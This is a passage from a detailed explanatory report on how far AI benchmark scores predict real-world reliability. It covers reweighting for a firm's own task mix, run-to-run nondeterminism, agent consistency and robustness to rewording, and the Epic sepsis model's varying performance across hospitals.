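The firm could divide the photographs into printed and handwritten ones, but each group would then contain fewer benchmark items. There may already be too few photographs. In a benchmark of 200 items, 20 would be photographs, and model A would get six of them wrong. That is an error rate of 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Because photographs are half of the firm's invoices, the reweighted estimate of 16.7% has a margin of about 10 points, compared with 3 for the original score. Reweighting a small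 benchmark towards its rarest items can therefore make the estimate too imprecise to use, even though it measures the right quantity.

The average for a kind of task can also hide large differences between its questions. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. The questions in one are about simple tables of data, and those in the other are about whether logical arguments are valid. In the table task, performance varied more between questions, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. An organisation that worked with tables might mostly have questions that the models nearly always get right, or mostly ones they nearly always get wrong, and in either case the 83% average would be a poor guide to how often they fail.

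Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, trace part of the problem to simple averages, which treat all questions as equally informative about a model's ability. Statistical methods that account for differences between questions can give two models with the same accuracy different ability estimates, because the models made their mistakes on different questions.

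The hardest differences to correct are those that nobody has thought to look for. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reviews research on spurious correlations, which are features that often accompany the right answer in the training data but have no causal connection with it. Image models have relied on backgrounds, and text models on infrequent words. Such a model can have high average accuracy but perform unacceptably on cases where the feature misleads it. In the accounts department, a model might have learned to approve invoices with the letterhead of a large, reliable supplier. It would do well on typed invoices in general but miss nearly every faulty one from that supplier, a category that no ordinary list of invoice types would include.

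*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that try to predict a model's accuracy on new data. The algorithms failed on datasets whose groups involved strong spurious correlations, but not when the researchers divided a set of images by the category of object. In that test, the rank correlation averaged over five algorithms was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each category, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Ordinary differences between types of case are therefore much easier to allow for than differences caused by a misleading feature.

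### When accuracy carries over to new data

The strongest evidence in favour of relying on test scores comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on images from the same source as their training data and on images from a different source. The new images included photographs from other collections, satellite images from later years, and wildlife camera images from new places. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on images from the original source against its accuracy on the new images.

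In most of these comparisons, the points lay close to a straight line. R², a measure of fit, is 1 if every point is exactly on the line. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a re-creation of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Older methods such as logistic regression followed the same line as modern neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more images moved it along the line. The better of two models on familiar images was therefore usually better on the new ones too.

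The line relating models' accuracy on familiar images to their accuracy on new ones was not the diagonal on which the two are equal, so the researchers could not assume that accuracy would stay the same. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If a new set of images lowered every model by 0.6 on that scale, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar images would fall to about 85%, and one with 90% to about 75%. The better model would stay ahead, but its error rate would triple. Finding the line requires testing several models on the new data.

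The ranking of the invoice models reversed because model B has the lower error rate on photographs and model A has the lower rate on everything else. If one model were better on every kind of invoice, it would rank first with any mix. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that the image models they tested rarely differed enough in their strengths to change the ranking, perhaps because they had learned the same task from the same images.

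Benchmark accuracy is a less reliable guide for an organisation comparing language models from different developers, because those models have learned from different data. On the wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found that the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones was different for models first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of images, than for models trained only on wildlife. Two models with the same accuracy on familiar images could therefore differ on new ones.

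In one medical dataset, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples. Their accuracy on samples from hospitals in their training data barely predicted their accuracy on samples from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

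The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images whose labels were correlated with geographic region. They also added random errors to the labels, with a probability of 0.5. When models had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those that did better on familiar images did worse on new ones. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those details change in the new data.

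Without the label errors, the relationship was positive again. It also stayed positive, though weaker, among models that had not fully memorised the wrong labels. The reversal therefore required an unusual combination of a misleading feature, many wrong labels and complete memorisation. It is a poor reason to distrust every ranking, but it shows that even a large lead on familiar data does not guarantee a lead elsewhere.

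### Predicting success on individual tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, address unfamiliar tasks by rating what each task demands instead of sorting tasks into kinds. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of applied science and the volume of material in the task. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or above". They used a language model to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks against these rubrics.

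The researchers then ran 15 language models on the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If an item demands 4 in quantitative reasoning and a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however good its other abilities are. They also trained an assessor for each model, like those in *PredictaBoard*, to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

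Zhou and colleagues measured the assessors by AUROC, which is the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model gets right than to a randomly chosen item that it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average AUROC across the models was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks that the assessor had not seen and 0.75 for entire benchmarks that it had not seen. Predicting from a benchmark average scores 0.5, because every item gets the same chance of success. They add that average accuracy carries over to some extent when the aim is to choose between systems.

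For the accounts department, 0.75 is the most relevant of these results, since its invoices would be at least as unfamiliar to the assessor as a new benchmark. Given one task the system gets right and one it gets wrong, an assessor at that level ranks them in the wrong order about one time in four. It could still help the department decide which invoices to send to a clerk, but it would be less useful for estimating the failure rate. On new benchmarks, the assessors' predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. If a system fails on 5% of invoices, an error of that size is almost as large as the failure rate.

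Prediction accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their test items cover too few combinations of demands and include too few very difficult tasks. If so, a larger and more varied set of items should improve the predictions.

The ratings also show that a category's name can describe its items poorly, which is a problem for reweighting by published categories. One set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also demands considerable ability in several other areas. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time contain only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill. A firm that gave extra weight to "reasoning" because its work requires reasoning might be weighting something else. With ratings for individual items, it could choose benchmark questions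 whose demands resemble those of its own work. *Scales++* (2025) already uses 16 of the scales to select small sets of items for cheaper evaluations.

### Why rankings survive better than failure rates

A ranking depends only on the difference between two models' error rates. When the task mix changes, that difference changes by

$$\sum_d (w_d - b_d)\,\big(e_d^{\text{A}} - e_d^{\text{B}}\big)$$

Any difficulty that the two models share cancels out, so it cannot change their order.

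The model that leads on the benchmark will still lead after the mix of tasks changes if its lead is larger than the share of cases that change kind multiplied by the range, across kinds, of the difference between the models' error rates. Model A's error rate is 5 points lower than model B's on typed invoices and 22 points higher on photographs, a range of 27 points. If 40% of cases change kind, the difference between the models' overall error rates could shift by up to 10.8 points. Model A leads by only 1.1 points, so even a much smaller shift could put model B ahead.

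Suppose model C has error rates of 3%, 7% and 33% on the three kinds of invoice. It is 2 or 3 points worse than model A on each. Because these gaps differ by only 1 point, the change in mix can shift the overall difference between the models by at most 0.4 points. Model A's error rate is 2.1 points lower on the benchmark (5.1% against 7.2%) and 2.5 points lower at the firm (16.7% against 19.2%). The department could correctly choose model A over model C from the published scores alone and still face more than three times as many errors as it had planned for.

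## How wording, formatting and repeated runs change the result

The invoice calculations so far have used a fixed error rate for each model on each kind of invoice. But a model may approve an invoice on Monday and refer the same invoice on Tuesday, or change its decision because someone typed two spaces instead of one. Most benchmark scores come from a single run with a single wording, so they don't measure how often this happens.

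### Why the same request can give different answers

The most familiar cause is random sampling. A language model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each possible next token, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that users can often choose. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "refer" 40%, so it refers the invoice in about four runs out of ten. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "approve" approaches 100%, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

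Answers still vary at temperature zero because of rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of each number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order in which a language model's server adds numbers can affect the model's answers, and that order depends partly on other customers' requests. The server handles many requests together in a batch, and its low-level arithmetic programs divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. The same server would return the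 same answers if it received the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send.

The company asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were the same. The better of their two versions took 42 seconds to process a batch of work that had previously taken 26.

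Some providers let users fix the "seed" of the random number generator, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the sampling and does not remove the batch effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the number and type of processors also changed the accuracy of reasoning models, even though the software always selected the most likely token.

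*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences barely affect token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. A clear-cut invoice should therefore get a more consistent decision than a borderline one. However, a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before it decides. If the top candidates for any of those tokens are nearly tied, a small numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and that can change the reasoning that follows.

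A model can word its answer differently without changing the result, as with Feynman's two birthplaces, which are both correct. The result changes more often when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps by calling tools, because one early difference can lead to different actions. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same model twice on 980 web-development tasks at temperature zero, and 113 (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. With another model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) changed.

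Variation between runs also makes small leads on a benchmark hard to interpret. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software-repair tasks in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. An agent's highest and lowest scores over its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a newly announced lead of two or three points may be only the result of a lucky run. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and it made one model, DeepSWE-preview, less accurate. That model solved 31.4% of the tasks at the temperature its developers suggest and 20.4% at zero.

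### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always completes the same 80% and fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Both would score about 80% on a single run of a benchmark.

To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat the tasks. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is an agent's chance of success on task *t*, and there are *N* tasks, then

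$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k} \qquad\qquad \text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} (2p_t - 1)^2$$

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all *k* runs. Outcome consistency is Rabanser and colleagues' single-task measure averaged over all tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
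| Success in at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.49 for consistency. By luck, it would succeed in all five runs on a third of the tasks, and those tasks would count as perfectly consistent.

The steady agent's failures are easier to predict. If the accounts department tests it on 2,000 old invoices, it gets a list of 400 that the agent cannot handle and can look for what they have in common. A similar list for the erratic agent is almost no use, because on the next run the agent would get about 320 of those 400 right and about 320 of the other 1,600 wrong. The department could predict how many invoices the agent would get wrong each month, but not which ones. If the landlord sends the same rent invoice every month, the steady agent will handle it correctly every time or never, while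 the erratic agent has only a 7% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers in Rabanser's group, argues that an organisation can target its safeguards at a fixed set of failures but not at unpredictable ones. That is slightly overstated, because repeated runs can expose unpredictable failures. If the department ran the erratic agent twice on each invoice and sent every disagreement to a clerk, the clerk would receive 32% of the invoices, and the agent would be wrong both times on only 4% of the total. The steady agent would give the same wrong answer both times, so it could overpay the same supplier every month unless someone found the pattern in its failures.

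Running an agent twice doubles the cost, and it is safe only if the agent proposes a payment rather than making one. The calculation also assumes that the two runs fail independently, which is only partly true of real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues report an average success rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview, and 63.5% and 49.1% for a stronger model, Devstral-2. If each agent had the same independent chance of success on every task and every run, pass^5 would have been about 0.5% and 10%. If each agent had either always succeeded or always failed on a given task, pass^5 would have equalled its average success rate. Both agents are therefore dependable on some tasks, while their results on others are largely chance.

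Reporting only an agent's best run makes it harder to see how reliably the agent performs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not reproduce that score.

### Fifteen models and four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent provides customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified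 ones.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting. The team then repeated the tasks with requests that a language model had rewritten in five ways to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and phrases like "latest census pls". Other tests changed the format of the data or made the agent's tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and a language model searched the records of the agent's work for broken rules.

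From these runs the researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm this does.

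Their overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Over about two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they leave fewer ways to proceed.

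Outcome consistency remained low, with agents often failing tasks they had solved in another run. Even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways and do not always use the same one.

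Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but the evidence on tool failures is weaker than it looks. The test injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, so the agent would have had to handle a fault itself in only about 2% of calls.

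Rewording the request reduced accuracy more, and the effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models' accuracy dropped sharply on GAIA. A τ-bench airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading may do no harm, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

### When an agent states its confidence

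Predictability has two parts, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues sort the answers into *B* bands of similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in band *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *ȳ<sub>b</sub>* is the share that were correct, and *c̄<sub>b</sub>* is the average stated confidence. An agent that stated 80% confidence on every invoice and got 80% of them right would have a perfect calibration score of 1. Its statements would still be useless for choosing which invoices to send to a clerk, since they would all be the same. Discrimination, which the researchers measure by AUROC, is the ability to give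 higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On that measure this agent would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

Calibration has improved noticeably from a low level in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The accounts department could use good calibration to estimate how many errors to expect, but it needs discrimination to decide which invoices a clerk should see.

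Recent models also broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of their remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind an accounts department would care about most.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Running at temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench airline test has only 26 tasks, so at 80% accuracy the margin of error can be about 15 percentage points either way, and small differences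 between models could be due to chance.

### Typos, synonyms and stray quotation marks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. It added typos, split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted irrelevant remarks and used a language model to paraphrase the question. Human and automated reviewers found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information.

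The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind, so a typical change would lower accuracy by less.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
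| Added remarks | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Quotation marks and blank lines caused serious problems for the small Llama model but only minor ones for the two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Typos and spacing changes made all three less accurate. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which is cheaper, and might have done better with more. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate, but the most damaging word changes still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning. The accounts department could remove stray quotation marks and doubled spaces with a few lines of code before the text reached the model, but a misspelt part name would be much harder to correct.

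*perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a tool for making such changes, cites two *Brittlebench* figures misleadingly: accuracy losses of up to 12%, and a reversal of the ranking between two models in 63% of cases. The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* puts the largest loss at about 21%. Its 63% is the share of cases in which a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in any way. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swap is enough to alter the ranking. If the pairs swapped independently, each would need to swap in only about 6% of cases to produce the 63%. A buyer comparing two particular models is therefore much less likely to see their ranking reverse than Tran's wording suggests, unless their scores are close.

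Romanou and colleagues also separated the effect of wording from that of question difficulty. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation between right and wrong answers for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares are upper limits that may include some run-to-run variation.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive, reduced it by 1.64. On SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, scores for overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points respectively.

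Some of the loss on MMLU probably occurred because the synonyms really did make some questions harder. In one of Kostić and colleagues' examples, "Hierarchy of needs", Maslow's theory in psychology, becomes "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a person who had studied the theory hesitate. On SQuAD, the researchers protected the words of the answer, and the synonyms did less damage. The added difficulty may also explain why synonyms look so harmful here when paraphrases barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score in *Brittlebench*.

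Model rankings on MMLU hardly changed in this study. The rank correlation between the original and the synonym version was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The 23 models scored between 13% and 86%, so most were too far apart to change places. The six models in *Brittlebench* had closer scores. On AMEGA, a test of medical advice on which many models scored similarly, the correlation fell to 0.89.

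A model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Tran found that swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely changed its accuracy, because the new mistakes and accidental corrections cancelled out. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores also compare average accuracies, so a model could score near 1 even if many of its decisions changed. If fifty invoice decisions changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, the accounts department would be unable to explain them to a supplier.

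### Whether higher accuracy removes the problem

Reliability needs to be measured separately because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is strictly true only of a model that never fails. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

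The mathematics supports both sides, depending on the accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so the average is a poor guide to it. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The point about harder benchmarks matters less to an organisation than to researchers, because the department's invoices do not get harder when a better model appears. For simple work, the objection may therefore become correct quite soon.

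In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, temperature or added noise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

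On IMDB, where models decide whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy was between 95% and 97%. The models gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random, that share would have been between 33% and 54%. On easy tasks, then, these models are more consistent than erratic, and most of their errors fall on the same few reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on such tasks and that researchers could give robustness less attention.

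Their findings conflict with the others less than their conclusion does. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA questions, but they measured robustness by dividing accuracy after a change by accuracy before it. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on easy questions and from 40% to 36% on hard ones, both get a robustness score of 0.9. Counting unchanged answers would probably make the easy questions look more robust. *Brittlebench* reports the share of variation that comes from wording, and this share can stay high while the total variation shrinks. The 92.4% comes largely from comparing very different tasks, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science, whereas Rabanser and colleagues compared models on the same tasks.

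The evidence does not fully support the advice to pay less attention to robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models and no agents that use tools, and agents produce the most erratic results. Even on film reviews, between 6% and 19% of the answers changed in at least one of the 24 versions. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model gave the same answer to every version of 78% of the questions, compared with 56% for the smaller one.

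## How the same model performs at different sites and in different populations

A model that answers the same case consistently can still fail more often in one organisation than in another, because the organisations deal with different people and transactions. Hospitals are an unusually good source of evidence, since many use the same commercial models and some publish their results.

The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely implemented of these models in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, designed the model to warn staff in time. The model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes,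 and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### From a risk score to an alert

Most studies of the model report its AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Suppose two patients who develop sepsis score 40 and 12, and three patients without sepsis score 30, 8 and 3. Of the six pairs with one patient from each group, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

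With a threshold of 25, the hospital would get alerts for the patients who scored 40 and 30. Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, would be one in two. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one, would be two in three. At a second hospital, every score might be half as high, perhaps because doctors there order fewer tests. The AUROC would still be 0.83, since the scores would rank the patients in the same order, but nobody would reach 25 and the hospital would get no alerts.

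Staff who receive an alert want to know how likely it is to be right. This is its positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate *b*, the share of patients who develop sepsis. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{PPV} = P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{sepsis})\,P(\text{sepsis})}{P(\text{alert})} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times b}{\text{sensitivity}\times b + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-b)}$$

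The denominator adds up everyone who triggers an alert, first the patients with sepsis and then the others.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report that a University of Michigan evaluation of the model's first version had a base rate of 6.6%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. At those rates, 66 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model alerts for 22 of them and for 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so its PPV is 22/181, or 12%. A later study at the same hospital, with the same threshold and almost the same AUROC, had a lower base rate of 4.9% and found a PPV of 8%.

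### Version 1 outside the developer's data

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which estimates a patient's risk *p* from a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

The *x<sub>j</sub>* are facts from the patient's record, such as age or blood pressure, and the *β<sub>j</sub>* are their weights. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure favours small weights, so the model is less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. Epic fitted the weights to records from three health care organisations.

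Epic reported an AUROC interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. Patel and colleagues combined three independent studies with 11 sets of hospital results and got 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). At 0.65, if you pair a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't, the model ranks them in the wrong order about one time in three, compared with roughly one in five in Epic's figures. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's interval.

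The pooled figure is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital, because almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the one with the lowest rate, 4%. A likely reason is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients, whose records look similar to those of sepsis patients. The higher sepsis rate would not by itself lower AUROC, which compares patients with sepsis to patients without it regardless of how many there are of each.

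Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones comes from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and got an AUROC of 0.63.

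### How antibiotic orders tie the model to local practice

Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. An order is good evidence of sepsis only if doctors rarely prescribe antibiotics for other reasons, and how often they do so varies between hospitals.

Suppose that in the developer's data, 60% of patients who went on to develop sepsis had an antibiotic order, compared with 10% of the others. In the simplest case, where the order is independent of the other predictors, the model learns to multiply a patient's odds of sepsis by six when the record contains an antibiotic order. At another hospital, surgeons routinely prescribe antibiotics to prevent infection, and the figures are 60% and 30%. An order there should only double the odds. If the model still multiplied them by six, its estimated odds would be three times too high for every patient with an order, and the hospital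 would get many false alerts for surgical patients.

Orders also affect the timing of alerts. If a high score follows from a doctor's decision to treat, the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says the team suspects that some of the model's data reflects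 clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

Reliance on doctors' orders probably explains only part of the final drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, because less information is available early in a hospital stay. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, by 0.15. The study covers only one hospital, so it shows that the Epic model depends on clinicians' behaviour there but does not measure how much that dependence lowers performance elsewhere.

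Results from Houston are consistent with the timing problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments that used version 1 of the model with Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Only 14.7% of patients with sepsis triggered an alert in the six hours before sepsis began, and the PPV was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, the PPV was 31.4%, but half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had started.

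Ostermayer and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to the race and ethnicity of their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black, unlike the patients in Epic's data. Their figures do not establish this. They report how often each group had sepsis but not how accurate the model was for each group, and their definition of sepsis differed from Epic's.

### Version 2 at four health systems

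In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses gradient-boosted trees. These are a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can also fine-tune version 2 on data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model first. To compare the sites, they found the score at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

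| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a large public-service hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, yet its alerts were less likely to be right than those at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) because sepsis was less common among its patients. Of 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, 180 develop sepsis and 108 of them trigger an alert. So do 393 (4%) of the other 9,820, which makes the PPV 108/501, or about 22%. Of 10,000 patients at OHSU, 640 develop sepsis and 384 of them trigger an alert, as do 1,123 (12%) of the other 9,360. The PPV there is 384/1,507, or about 25%. These PPVs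 differ slightly from the published 20% and 26% because the published specificities are rounded.

An alert multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 15 at MetroHealth and 5 at OHSU. The multiplier is three times as large at MetroHealth, but a patient's odds before any alert are nearly four times as high at OHSU. If the two sites swapped base rates and kept their own sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be about 51% at MetroHealth and about 8% at OHSU.

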